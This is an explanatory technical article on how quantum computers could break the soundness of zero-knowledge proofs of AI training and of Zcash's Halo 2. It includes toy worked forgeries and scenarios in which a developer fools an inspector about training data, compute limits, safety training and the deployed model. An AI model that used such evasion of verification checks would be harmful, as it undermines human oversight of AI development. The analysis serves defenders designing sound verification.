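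The researchers tested ZKAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights. Circuits work with whole numbers, so training inside one involves rounding, which lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The cheapest run within 1% of normal accuracy cost $282. The costs for whole training runs are estimates, because the researchers did the training and then calculated what the proofs would have cost.

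ZKAudit makes its proofs with Zcash's halo2 software, which can use either KZG commitments or an inner-product argument. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the inner-product version needs no trusted setup, but they chose KZG because its proofs are smaller. A KZG proof for one training step of the image classifier is 9 kilobytes. ZKAudit therefore needs a trusted setup, although Halo 2 is known for not needing one. Its parameters come from the Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony, which had over 75 participants at the time.

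An attacker who recovered that τ could forge proofs in both stages. She would not have to forge a whole run, because a single forged batch in the middle of an honest run could replace the weights with any others. The protocol's security analysis assumes that one broken proof breaks the whole protocol.

### Which other systems are exposed

A recovered τ helps a forger only against systems that use the string it was recovered from. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves training steps with a commitment scheme called Hyrax, which has no τ because its parameters are random group elements. Binding still depends on the discrete logarithm being hard to compute, so a quantum computer could break it by finding the hidden relations between those elements. zkDL runs on BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's ceremony used, but it does not use the ceremony's string, so Ethereum's τ would not help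 someone forge a zkDL proof.

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, uses the same curve and the same kind of commitment. Its bound on a cheating prover's chance of success includes a term for the chance of solving a discrete logarithm. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper gives Hyrax as a representative commitment scheme, so the system probably belongs in the same group.

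The system most likely to survive is Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024). It proves each training step and combines the proofs into a single 1.63-megabyte proof, however long the run was. The proofs of individual steps use Orion, a commitment scheme built from hash functions, according to *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (Nam, 2023). Shor's algorithm does not help against hash functions, but Kaizen as a whole survives only if the layer that combines the proofs also avoids discrete logarithms.

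A scheme based on hash functions can still be unsound. Cryptographers have twice found Orion unsound, the second time with practical attacks that need no quantum computer. Kaizen's users would have to check whether their version of Orion has the same flaws.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Commitments | What a quantum attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training steps and audits | A few million weights | KZG, from the Perpetual Powers of Tau | τ, once for every proof |
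| Sun and colleagues | Training steps | 10 million | Hyrax, on BLS12-381 | Discrete logarithms between public elements |
| Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning steps | 13 billion | Probably Hyrax | Probably the same |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model's score on a test | 13 billion | Hyrax-style, on BLS12-381 | The same |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Training steps | 10 million | Orion, from hashes | Shor's algorithm does not help, if the outer layer also uses hashes |

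*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses Merkle trees, among other tools, to commit to data, but the system's row depends on the commitments inside the proofs.

### The inspector's claim in full

Suppose the inspector also has a list of excluded books and a set of safety exercises that must come last in the training. The fingerprints of the list and the exercises are B and S. The public inputs to the proof are W, D, B and S. P and C are not inputs, because the circuit fixes the procedure and the amount of computing.

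An honest developer proves that she knows a dataset, a final model and every intermediate model for which all of these hold:

1. The dataset, with its padding, hashes to D.
2. The final model, with its padding, hashes to W.
3. Training starts from agreed initial weights, and each later model follows from the previous one by the rules of P.
4. No example in the dataset is too similar to a book on the list behind B.
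5. The last batches consist of the exercises behind S.

Real policies could add more conditions. Akgül and colleagues also bind the data's licences and set quotas for the data each training pass may use.

If the proof uses KZG, a forger who has τ can ignore all five conditions. She enters the four fingerprints and chooses the rest of the proof to fit them. She could even pick W at random instead of hashing anything, and the inspector's verifier would accept a proof about a model that does not exist.

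### Four false claims

Suppose the developer trained on pirated books. She could publish the true D and forge the fourth condition, but if a court ordered her to open D, she could open it only to the dataset containing the books. Forging the third condition is safer. She assembles a clean dataset that she never trained on, publishes its hash as D, and forges a proof that training on it produced W. She can honestly prove that this dataset contains no pirated books, and she can hand it over if a court asks. Only an attempt to retrain the model would expose her.

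Now suppose the compute limit allows 1,000 batches and she trained on 10,000. The inspector has counted the circuit's operations, so she can't hide the extra batches by changing the circuit. She uses the permitted circuit and forges a proof that 1,000 batches lead to W, although she never did that run. The inspector's count is correct for the circuit, so it doesn't expose the forgery.

If the developer skipped the safety exercises, she can use the same method to forge a proof that the last batches contained them. The inspector could question the model and would have reason to doubt the proof if the model readily helped with dangerous requests. But the model might have learned to refuse such requests in some other way, so refusals would not show that the developer followed the procedure.

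The developer can tell the fourth lie after the inspection. Suppose the inspector has approved the model behind W, and the developer then serves the public a different one. To reassure users, she attaches to each answer a proof that the approved model produced it. Such proofs already exist for language models, and *zkLLMPoT* describes them as a way to catch this substitution. With τ, she can forge this proof for an answer from any model. Users cannot hash the model themselves because they do not have access to it.

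None of these forgeries requires any training. A forger working at about the speed of ZKAudit's verifier could fake proofs of a thousand single-image training steps in about ten seconds. An honest developer would need nearly four days to prove the same steps at the highest precision, in addition to the time spent training.

### Claims about somebody else's model

A ZKAudit proof does not identify who made it, so an outsider with τ can make claims about a model she has never seen. Suppose an honest developer has published W. A rival with τ fills a dataset with pirated novels, hashes it to get D′, and forges a proof that training on that dataset produced W. The developer replies with her genuine proof about D. Both proofs pass, and the inspector cannot tell from the proofs alone which is genuine. The rival can even open D′ in full, because she assembled the dataset herself.

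The inspector can prevent this by accepting a proof only if the developer has signed it together with its public inputs. The signature scheme has to resist quantum computers. With an ordinary elliptic-curve signature, the attacker could run Shor's algorithm again, this time on the developer's public key, and sign as the developer. Even a secure signature only shows who submitted the proof, so it doesn't stop developers from lying about their own models.

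### Checks that still work

D and W are plain hashes in this example, so they remain binding, and the inspector can still compare a copy of the model with W. She can also rerun part of the training. The developer publishes a hash of the model after every batch, the inspector picks some batches at random, and the developer reveals the weights and data for those batches so that she can redo the arithmetic. If half the batches are false, ten random checks will miss all of them about one time in a thousand. If only one batch in a thousand is false, ten checks will find a false one about 1% of the time.

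To fool an inspector who reruns some of the training batches, a careful forger would do a real run on clean data and add one false batch that swaps in the weights she wants. She would probably escape detection, but she would have to pay for the real run. Rerunning batches also requires the developer to show the inspector some of the weights and data that the proof was supposed to keep secret, and both sides have to make their hardware give matching results.

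*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using partial rerunning to check that a developer followed a declared safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The checks would use FlexHEGs, proposed secure devices attached to AI chips. The paper says such devices could give access to code "in a zero-knowledge manner", meaning that the hardware would inspect the code without disclosing it. A recovered τ would not affect that, but if a device signed its reports with elliptic-curve keys, a quantum computer could be used to forge its signature, as with the developer's.

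The forger also cannot fake physical measurements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a computing cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used. In the compute example, the permitted run of 1,000 batches would account for only a tenth of the work the cluster did.

Even an honest training proof could not replace such measurements, because it shows that a run of the permitted size produces W but can't show that the developer ran nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with this by accounting for all large-scale computing, so that every large block must belong to some permitted activity.

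Even then, the developer could mislead an inspector who accepts succinct proofs as explanations for the work she has measured. It could forge nine more proofs, each about a permitted run. Her measurements would still be correct, and the false explanation would account for all of them. To detect the forgery, she would have to tie each proof to the recorded traffic or rerun some of the work.

### What an accepted proof is worth

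An accepted proof should change the inspector's mind only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(accepted proof if true) / P(accepted proof if false).

As long as nobody knows τ, the probability that a false claim comes with an accepted proof is tiny (ignoring software bugs), so one accepted proof outweighs almost any doubt about the claim. If every liar can forge proofs, that probability is 1, the same as for a true claim, so an accepted proof doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

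There is a long stretch between these extremes, because the inspector won't know who has τ. Suppose she thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true before she sees a proof, and that honest developers always provide one. If she puts the chance that a lying developer could forge a proof at 1%, an accepted proof raises her belief to 99.8%. At 10% it rises to 97.6%, and at 50% to 89%. Once she is sure that any liar could do it, her belief stays at 80%. Proofs thus lose their value gradually as suspicion grows, and they could lose much of it through a rumour, even if nobody had built the machine. (A proof that she can reliably date to before anyone could have had τ keeps its value.)

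An accepted proof can even make a developer's claim less believable. Honest proving takes a lot of computation and forging takes almost none, so honest developers may be less likely than liars to submit proofs. If only half of the honest developers had the resources to prove their claims while every liar submitted a forgery, an accepted proof would lower the inspector's belief in a claim from 80% to 67%.

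The inspector also can't recover the lost evidence by asking for more proofs. Ten proofs about the same run, or one with twice as many conditions, would burden an honest developer but take the forger only a few more seconds.

### The objection from scale

No published system has proved the full training of a frontier model. *zkLLMPoT* calls proving the whole process "prohibitively expensive" for models of the kind behind today's chatbots. It instead proves only how well a finished model scores on test sequences that the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations it covers takes 131 seconds, a total added up from separate benchmarks on synthetic inputs. The resulting proof would not show what data or computing went into the model.

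Systems that prove training are much further from the frontier. At its highest precision, ZKAudit would need about 59 days on one machine to prove a single pass through a dataset of 15,557 skin photographs. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove a training step on 16 examples, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. zkDL proves a step on 64 examples in under a second, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it leaves out the softmax, a function that most classifiers and language models need. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursive proofs to recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. Fine-tuning seems to be the closest anyone has come to proving training for current language models. Liao and colleagues report proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, and Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar method.

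No international agreement on AI appears to rely on such proofs either. Sun and colleagues suggest a government agency as the verifier, and Akgül and colleagues have regulated industries in mind, but these are only proposals. The proposals discussed above for verifying international agreements rely more on hardware, measurements and rerunning. If someone recovered the τ behind the Perpetual Powers of Tau tomorrow, cryptocurrency users would be the first people harmed.

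The objection is right about the present, but forgers don't face the same limits of scale as honest developers. An honest prover's work grows with the size of the model and the length of the run, while a forger's work hardly grows. Someone would still have to build a verification key for the larger circuit, but a system that proves each step separately can reuse one key for the whole run. A forger who knows τ could then forge a proof about a frontier model's training years before any honest developer could produce a real one.

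For now, claiming to have proved a frontier training run would give the forger away. An inspector who knows that nobody can afford to prove such a run honestly should reject the proof even if her verifier accepts it. As honest proving gets cheaper, the inspector will lose this reason to reject such proofs.

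## How Bulletproofs and Halo 2 fail without a trusted setup

Bulletproofs and Halo 2 have a *transparent setup*, meaning that anyone can generate the parameters by hashing public text. There is no secret number, so nobody has to hold a ceremony or trust that somebody deleted a share. The cryptocurrency Monero uses Bulletproofs to prove facts about hidden payments, and Zcash uses Halo 2 for private transactions. But both proof systems also rely on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could calculate a number from their parameters that is about as useful to a forger as τ.

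### Commitments from hashed generators

Both systems use *Pedersen vector commitments*. The parameters include one generator for each coefficient of a polynomial (G₀, G₁ and so on) and one extra generator, H. To commit to f(X) = f₀ + f₁X, the prover picks a random number s, called the blinding, and computes

C = f₀G₀ + f₁G₁ + sH.

In the toy group, let G₀ = [5], G₁ = [6] and H = [3]. A commitment to 3 + 2X with blinding factor 5 is 3[5] + 2[6] + 5[3] = [42] = [8].

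On a real curve, designers hash a short text to get each generator, so anyone can repeat the calculation. For example, *Orchard Quantum Recoverability* (Hopwood and Grigg, 2025), a proposal to change Zcash's private transactions, lists a generator made by hashing the texts "z.cash:Orchard" and "G". The hash has to produce the coordinates of a point directly. If it produced a number a and the setup published aG, everyone would know a and could work out how the generators were related.

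The blinding hides the polynomial completely. For every other polynomial of the same length, exactly one blinding gives the same C, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which polynomial the prover used. C therefore has an opening to every polynomial of that length, and the commitment is binding only as long as nobody can find a second opening.

No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Babbush and colleagues contrast Pedersen commitments with ElGamal commitments, which also use elliptic curves but fail in the opposite way, because a quantum attacker can read the hidden value but can't change it. Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, can switch its private transactions from Pedersen to ElGamal commitments, which would protect the money supply but sacrifice privacy.

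### One round of halving

A KZG opening is a single point that the verifier checks with a pairing. With hashed generators, the prover needs a longer procedure, the *inner-product argument* (IPA). The name refers to f(z), which is the inner product of the coefficients (f₀, f₁, ...) and the powers (1, z, ...). Each round of the argument replaces these two lists with lists half as long, so the prover doesn't have to send every coefficient.

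This example reuses 3 + 2X, but without blinding, so C = 3[5] + 2[6] = [10]. The prover claims that f(3) = 9. Both sides subtract 9G₀ from the commitment, as Halo 2 does, which gives K = [10] − 9[5] = [16]. K commits to −6 + 2X, or 11 + 2X modulo 17, and the prover now has to show that this polynomial is zero at X = 3. The inner product of the coefficients (11, 2) and the powers (1, 3) is 11 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 17, which is zero modulo 17.

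The argument uses another hashed generator, U, to keep track of inner products. Let U = [2]. The prover multiplies each coefficient by the other coefficient's generator and power, and sends the results:

- L = 11G₁ + (11 × 3)U = [132] = [13]
- R = 2G₀ + (2 × 1)U = [14]

The verifier replies with a random number x, say 4. They then fold each pair into a single item:

- The coefficients become 11 + 4 × 2 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17.
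- The powers become 4 × 1 + 3 = 7.
- The generators become 4G₀ + G₁ = [26] = [9].
- The commitment becomes L + 4K + 16R = [301] = [12].

The prover sends the folded coefficient, 2. The verifier checks it against the folded commitment, and the check passes because 2[9] + (2 × 7)[2] = [46] = [12].

To see why this works, write the coefficients as a₀ and a₁ and multiply the folded coefficient by the folded generator:

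(a₀ + xa₁)(xG₀ + G₁) = x(a₀G₀ + a₁G₁) + a₀G₁ + x²a₁G₀.

The first term on the right is x times the commitment K, and L and R supply the other two. The same expansion holds for the powers, and the coefficient of U records the inner product. If the inner product were not zero, the right side would have an unwanted multiple of U proportional to x. The prover had to fix L and R before seeing x, so she could cancel that multiple for at most two values of x.

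A polynomial with about a million coefficients takes 20 rounds, so the prover sends 40 points instead of one. The verifier also has to fold a million generators, although Halo 2 can postpone that work and do it once for many proofs.

With blinding, the prover also adds random multiples of H to L and R, and reveals the total blinding at the end. Halo 2 also mixes in a random polynomial so that the last coefficient reveals nothing about the original ones. In practice, x comes from a hash.

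### Relations between generators

All of this assumes that the prover does not know a *discrete-log relation*, a linear equation between the generators such as

c₀G₀ + c₁G₁ + dH = 0,

in which the numbers are not all zero. Anyone with two different openings of the same commitment can subtract one from the other to get such an equation. In the other direction, anyone who has an equation can add it to an opening to get another opening. Breaking the binding of a Pedersen commitment is therefore exactly as hard as finding a relation.

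This assumption is simpler than the one behind KZG. The generators do not encode powers of a secret, so Cheon's classical shortcut does not apply. Halo 2's usual curves, Pallas and Vesta, also have no practical pairing, so the method that weakens BN254 does not work on them. The transparent system is therefore more secure against classical attackers, even ignoring the risk that a setup ceremony leaks its secret.

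In a group of prime size, every generator is a multiple of every other, so a relation between them always exists. Here 4G₀ = [20] = [3], so H = 4G₀. On a real curve, an ordinary computer can't feasibly find the multiplier, and hashing ensures that nobody knew it in advance. Shor's algorithm finds it from G₀ and H, just as it finds τ from [1] and [τ].

Babbush and colleagues expect the computation to need about the same resources on Pallas or Vesta as on Bitcoin's curve, so Pallas and Vesta may be slightly easier for a quantum computer to attack than the curves that KZG uses.

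### How one logarithm changes a value

Suppose an attacker has computed H = 4G₀ and has committed to 3 + 2X with blinding 5. The value at X = 3 is 9, but she would like to claim 15. She raises the constant term by 6. To compensate, she lowers the blinding by 6/4, which is 10 modulo 17, and 5 − 10 leaves 12. Her new opening is 9 + 2X with blinding 12:

9[5] + 2[6] + 12[3] = [93] = [8].

The commitment is unchanged, but the polynomial's value at 3 is now 9 + 6 = 15. She can run the inner-product argument honestly on the new polynomial, and the verifier will accept.

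The same step works for any false value. If H = hG₀ and she wants to claim y′ instead of y, she adds y′ − y to the constant term and subtracts (y′ − y)/h from the blinding. The constant term contributes the same amount at every point, so the single logarithm h lets her claim any value at any point, even if the list has a million generators.

Some systems need short proofs but not secrecy, so they leave out the blinding. For them, a logarithm between G₀ and G₁ is enough for the attack. In the toy group, G₁ = 8G₀. If the attacker raises the coefficient of X by ε and lowers the constant term by 8ε, the commitment stays the same and the value at z changes by ε(z − 8). At z = 3, she needs a change of 6, so ε is −6/5, or 9 modulo 17. This turns 3 + 2X into 16 + 11X. The commitment is still [10], and the value at 3 is 16 + 33 = 49, or 15 modulo 17.

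Her method fails only at z = 8, where both polynomials equal 2. G₀ and 8G₀ form a two-element powers-of-tau string with τ = 8, so this is the same exception that KZG has at z = τ. With a longer list of generators, she changes only two coefficients, and a randomly chosen z will almost never be one of the few points where that fails.

An attacker could also use the discrete logarithm between U and G₀, because U separates the inner product from the coefficients only if nobody can convert one into the other. Adding generators or removing the blinding therefore does not increase the number of logarithms an attacker has to compute.

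### Other people's commitments

In these examples, the attacker started with an opening she knew. A KZG forger doesn't need one, because she can open any point to any value once she has τ. But anyone who can get an inner-product argument accepted can also, with the help of an extractor, write the commitment as a combination of the generators. Knowing that H = 4G₀ doesn't tell the attacker how to do that for a point somebody else published.

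She can get an opening by running another quantum computation on the commitment. In the toy group, she would find that C = [8] is 5G₀, which is an opening to the constant polynomial 5 with no blinding. Using H = 4G₀, she can then change the opening to any other value. She would have to repeat the quantum computation for each further commitment made by someone else.

This difference matters less to the inspector when a developer lies about her own training, because she made the commitments herself and knows how to open them. The same is true of training-proof systems that use Hyrax, which is also built from Pedersen vector commitments. A dishonest developer needs only one discrete-logarithm relation between the generators to cheat.

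The difference helps an honest developer whose weights are fixed by a Pedersen commitment, because a rival would need an extra quantum run to open that commitment to different weights. In the running example, however, W and D are hashes. A rival who forges a proof about them makes every commitment in the proof herself, so she needs no extra run.

### Forging a Halo 2 proof

Halo 2 follows the same plan as PLONK, so the false statement from the PLONK forgery, that somebody knows square roots of both 4 and 3 modulo 17, can serve again. With P(X) = 5 − X, the verifier checks that

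A(r)² − P(r) = Q(r)·(r − 1)(r − 2),

where Q is the quotient polynomial. (The earlier example called it H, which is now a generator.) An attacker who knows that H = 4G₀ can proceed as follows.

1. She sends [3] and [6], which are H and 2H, as the commitments to A and Q.
2. She hashes the statement and the commitments. Suppose this gives r = 4, so P(4) = 1 and (4 − 1)(4 − 2) = 6.
3. She claims that A(4) = 5 and Q(4) = 4. The equation holds because 25 − 1 = 4 × 6.
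4. She opens the two commitments to these values.

For the opening of A, both sides subtract 5G₀ from the commitment. This leaves [3] − [25] = [12], which is 4H, a commitment with blinding 4 to the zero polynomial, which is zero at X = 4. For Q, they subtract 4G₀, which leaves [6] − [20] = [3]. This is H, a commitment to the zero polynomial with blinding 1.

The forger can run the halving rounds on a list of zeros with almost no work. L and R are random multiples of H, the last coefficient is 0, and the forger reveals the total blinding. The verifier's final check passes because every term in it is a multiple of H.

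A real circuit has many more columns, and Halo 2 merges their openings into one using weights derived from a hash. This doesn't stop the forger, because she knows which multiple of H each of her commitments is and can compute the multiple for their weighted sum. The verification key also contains commitments that describe the circuit. Their polynomials are public, so she can open them as an honest prover would.

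Because of these fixed columns and the random polynomial that Halo 2 mixes in, she can't run every round on zeros. Her work therefore grows with the number of rows in the circuit, whereas a KZG forger's hardly grows at all. But the random polynomial also helps her by making the last coefficient look random, as in an honest proof. She still needs no witness, so she does none of the training.

### Honest proofs about false openings

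An attacker sometimes doesn't have to forge a proof. A private payment system may hide an amount v in the commitment vG₀ + sH and use a Bulletproof to show that v lies in a permitted range. In the toy group, an amount of 3 with blinding 5 gives the commitment [30] = [13], and an amount of 9 with blinding 12 gives [81] = [13]. An attacker who receives a coin worth 3 can therefore treat it as a coin worth 9 and follow the protocol correctly to make a Bulletproof for 9.

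Babbush and colleagues describe this attack on Mimblewimble, the protocol that Litecoin uses for private transactions. Its Pedersen commitments use two fixed public points, which were chosen without a trusted setup ceremony. Because the points are fixed, one quantum computation gives an attacker a "tradable exploit" that she or a buyer can use repeatedly to create money.

If D were a Pedersen commitment, a developer could deceive the inspector in the same way, with an honest proof about a dataset she never trained on.

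### Whether "no trapdoor" means no reusable exploit

Halo 2 and Bulletproofs have no toxic waste. In the example, nobody chose the 4 in H = 4G₀, so no insider could have kept a copy, and no bribe or stolen laptop could have revealed it. People often conclude that there is no master secret for a quantum computer to find, but it could still compute the 4 from G₀ and H.

The discrete logarithm between two generators is in practice a trapdoor, even though nobody built it. It is fixed once the generators are chosen, and deriving them by hashing only ensures that nobody learned it while creating them. Anyone who computes it can check, keep and sell it, just as they could the trusted-setup secret τ. It works for every circuit and every statement whose proofs use those generators.

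Babbush and colleagues acknowledge in their general discussion that some protocols choose parameters so that no one learns the associated secrets, but that a quantum computer can still derive the secrets in certain protocols and reuse them. Their examples of protocols vulnerable to on-setup attacks include Bulletproofs and KZG.

One exploit can affect every project that uses the same generators. Many unrelated projects reuse the Perpetual Powers of Tau string because running a new ceremony is hard, so they are all exposed at once. Projects with transparent setups can easily get different generators by hashing different text, but those that keep a library's default text will share the same ones.

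### Google and Zcash on the Orchard pool

The sources seem to disagree about Halo 2's best-known application, Orchard, a pool of private Zcash funds that has no trusted setup. Babbush and colleagues, writing when Orchard was Zcash's newest pool, praise its "resilience against quantum attacks on protocol parameters" in their introduction. Hopwood and Grigg, two Zcash developers, write that an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms would break the soundness of Orchard's proofs. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, an article on a site about quantum security, reports that, according to their proposal, one logarithm on either the Pallas or the Vesta curve is enough.

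Part of the disagreement comes from what each means by an attack on parameters. In their section on Zcash, Babbush and colleagues say that Orchard removed the vulnerability to "these on-setup attacks", meaning the recovery of toxic waste like Sapling's. That is narrowly correct, since Orchard has no τ to recover. They don't claim that Orchard is safe, and a little later they warn that quantum computers will be able to break the soundness of Zcash's proofs and create counterfeit funds.

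The broader phrase in the paper's introduction is harder to defend. Orchard is also vulnerable by the standard the paper applies to Mimblewimble, because Orchard's generators are fixed public parameters and an attacker who learns a relation between two of them has a reusable backdoor.

The Zcash developers warn about both Pallas and Vesta because Orchard uses the two curves for different purposes. Its proofs use commitments on Vesta, so an attacker who finds a relation there can forge proofs as shown above. Its *notes*, the records of who owns which amount, use commitments on Pallas. Hopwood and Grigg explain that an attacker with relations on Pallas could create one note and spend another with the same commitment and a greater value. She would not have to forge the proof, so breaking either curve is enough to attack Orchard.

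One logarithm is also enough to break Orchard's note commitment, but the attacker has to choose it with some care. The commitment splits the note's data into ten-bit pieces and uses each piece to select a generator from a table. An attacker can compute the logarithm of the difference between two table entries with respect to the blinding generator. She can then replace the piece that selects one entry with the piece that selects the other, for example in the amount, and adjust the blinding to keep the commitment the same.

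In July 2026, Zcash opened Ironwood, a newer pool than Orchard. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that Ironwood also uses Halo 2. Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* says that the new note format does not make the protocol post-quantum. It only prepares the funds for a later move to another system.

### Comparison with KZG

| | KZG with a ceremony | Inner-product argument with hashed generators |
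|---|---|---|
| Who could have cheated before quantum computers | Anyone who obtained every participant's share | Nobody, as far as the setup is concerned |
| What a quantum attacker recovers | τ | One relation, such as h in H = hG₀ |
| Whether the forger must know an opening | No | Yes; each commitment by someone else takes another quantum run |
| Work per false opening | A few hundred point additions | Usually grows with the length of the polynomial |
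| Cost of fresh parameters | A new ceremony | Hashing a new text |
| Whether designers can swap out the commitment | Yes in PLONK, no in Groth16 | Yes for single proofs; hard where the design merges proofs |

A transparent setup doesn't protect against mistakes in the circuit. In June 2026, Zcash's developers disclosed that Orchard's Halo 2 circuit was missing a constraint. According to BlockSec (2026), the flaw could have let someone counterfeit funds undetectably. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that it had been there since Orchard's launch in 2022. An attacker could have exploited it without a quantum computer, though nobody has confirmed that anyone did.

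Fresh parameters are easy to generate, but they delay the attacker by only one quantum run, which might take about 20 minutes on a machine like the one in Google's estimate. A verifier could get more protection by choosing the text from which the parameters are derived only after a developer announces a claim, and setting a short deadline for the proof. An attacker whose machine needs ten days to compute one logarithm would miss a one-day deadline. The verifier would have to rebuild the verification key for each claim, and an honest developer would also have to meet the deadline, which rules out this approach for most training runs.

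The last row is debatable. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* summarises a paper by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, who labels it as not peer reviewed. Renz argues that designers could replace KZG in PLONK with a hash-based commitment and keep the circuit, whereas in Halo 2 the halving rounds are part of the verifier's equation. Halo 2 can also merge the unfinished checks of many proofs into one, which requires commitments that can be added together. Renz knows of no post-quantum commitment that does the same job about as efficiently.

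His argument is convincing for designs that merge proofs in this way, but less so for a single Halo 2 proof. Developers have already replaced the inner-product argument there with KZG, so they could presumably replace it with a hash-based commitment too, though they would have to write and audit a new prover and verifier.

A new proof system would not be enough for Zcash. Hopwood and Grigg point out that an attacker could still find second openings for the existing notes. It would be enough for the inspector in the running example, because W and D are hashes.

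### Halo 2 with KZG

Since Halo 2 can use either commitment scheme, an inspector can't tell from the name alone which attack applies. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2* describes a flaw that affected both Zcash's main version and a fork by Privacy & Scaling Explorations, the group behind the Perpetual Powers of Tau. The flaw arose when a circuit opened the same polynomial at the same point more than once. It was unrelated to quantum computers, affected no known circuit in use, and has since been fixed in both versions.

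ZKAudit uses the KZG version of Halo 2, whose commitments differ from Orchard's. A relation between Orchard's generators would therefore not help an attacker forge ZKAudit's training proofs, nor would the τ behind those proofs help forge Orchard's.

The inspector can use the verifier's parameters to tell whether a proof uses KZG or the inner-product argument. If they include [τ] in a second curve group and the verifier computes a pairing, the proof uses KZG. If they contain a list of hashed generators and the verifier folds them, it uses the inner-product argument. A Halo 2 proof on Pallas or Vesta can't use KZG, because those curves have no practical pairing. A proof on BN254 or BLS12-381 could use either, since a curve that supports pairings also supports Pedersen commitments.

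## Old proofs, detection and replacement parameters

Once somebody may have recovered τ, an inspector has to decide what to do about the proofs she already holds and about new ones. Andreas Renz treats these as separate problems in *Post-Quantum Risk in Deployed Zero-Knowledge Architectures* (30 June 2026), which is not peer reviewed. Marin Ivezic, who summarises the paper in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, could find no independent scholarly citations of it by 12 August.

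Renz uses *forward forgery* to mean new false proofs that pass because a verifier still accepts the old format. *Retroactive trust erosion* is the loss of confidence in old proofs, including honest ones, once nobody can distinguish them from forgeries. The inspector can prevent forward forgery by refusing new proofs in the old format. To keep trusting an old proof, she has to know when it was made.

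### Proofs with a reliable date

If nobody could compute τ in 2026, and the inspector can show that a proof existed then, the proof will be as convincing in 2046 as it was when the developer made it. If she can't date the proof, she has no reason to believe it, because someone who has since computed τ could have forged it an hour ago.

An old proof's date must come from evidence that a quantum attacker cannot forge. A notary's signed timestamp is not enough if the notary uses an elliptic-curve signature, because the attacker can forge one dated 2026. A record that relies only on hashes avoids this problem. For example, a register could hash each day's proofs together with the previous day's hash and print the result in a newspaper. To add a forged proof to an entry from 2026, the attacker would have to find a different list of proofs with the same hash, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help with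 that.

A blockchain can serve the same purpose as the newspaper, but some blockchains are harder to rewrite than others. Rewriting Bitcoin's history would take an enormous number of hash computations. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer able to compute Bitcoin's hash function in one microsecond would still have an effective rate of only 0.25 trillion hashes per second, compared with 110 trillion for one popular mining machine. Ethereum instead relies on validators who sign blocks with elliptic-curve keys. Someone with the keys of more than two thirds of them could approve two conflicting histories, though computing that many keys would take 20 fast quantum computers more than nine months. Anyone with an old copy of the chain could expose a rewritten one, so the danger is greatest for an inspector who arrives later and has no copy.

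Each entry in the record should include the proof, the statement and the verification key. Publishing only the hashes W and D in 2026 dates the model and the dataset, but the developer could still forge a proof about them in 2040. If she records a proof without its verification key, she could invent a key years later that makes the proof pass, without a quantum computer. In the toy version of Groth16, she could record the arbitrary elements [10], [7] and [12] now and later choose α = 2, β = 3, γ = 1 and δ = 6. The proof then passes for the statement x = 9, because 10 × 7 = 70 and 6 + 9 + 6 × 12 = 87 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 17.

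It is harder to say how early a proof's date has to be, since somebody could build the first capable machine in secret. Suppose a company demonstrates one publicly in 2036, and the inspector thinks a government could have had one as early as 2033. She can rely on proofs dated before 2033. For proofs dated from 2033 to 2036, she has to estimate the chance that the developer had access to τ.

An honest developer whose proofs have no reliable date can prove the same statements again in a system that does not rely on discrete logarithms, provided that she kept the data, the weights and the intermediate values, and that W and D are plain hashes. It is not enough to prove in the new system that she holds an old proof that passes the old verifier, because a forger could prove that too. Ivezic likewise notes that when one proof verifies another, the outer proof does not restore the binding that the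 inner one has lost.

Renz recommends that organisations decide in advance how to treat old records. They could require that a proof was valid when they accepted it, or that it remains valid under their current verifier. The first rule is safe only for proofs with a reliable date. The second would invalidate every old training proof when the verifier changes.

### How a forgery could come to light

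Because forged proofs can have the same distribution as honest ones, the inspector has to look for evidence outside the proof.

Two contradictory openings of one KZG commitment would be conclusive evidence that somebody had broken the scheme, but they would also let anyone forge other openings at the same point. In the toy group, the true opening of [15] at 3 and the false one together reveal that [1/(τ − 3)] is [6]. To open [15] to 7 instead of the true value, 16, anyone can add nine copies of [6] to the true opening, [11], which gives [65] = [14]. The verifier accepts because 14 × 3 and 15 − 7 both equal 8 modulo 17. This works only at the point 3, so it does not help forge proofs whose points come from a hash. A forger who wants to keep her advantage has good reason to avoid contradictory openings, and if she makes all the commitments herself, she never needs to open one twice.

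An impossible total is another sign of forgery, but it can appear very late. Babbush and colleagues give the example of Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hides which deposit each withdrawal came from. Suppose 1,000 people each deposit one coin, and a forger makes 300 false withdrawals. The next 700 people to withdraw get their money, and the 701st finds the pool empty. Until then, the public record shows no more withdrawals than deposits, as in an honest pool.

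Zcash limits such losses with its Turnstile. Funds moving between its older private pools have to pass through a public one, so anyone can calculate how much each pool should contain, and total withdrawals from a pool can't exceed total deposits. However, a counterfeiter who withdraws before honest users do can still take their money.

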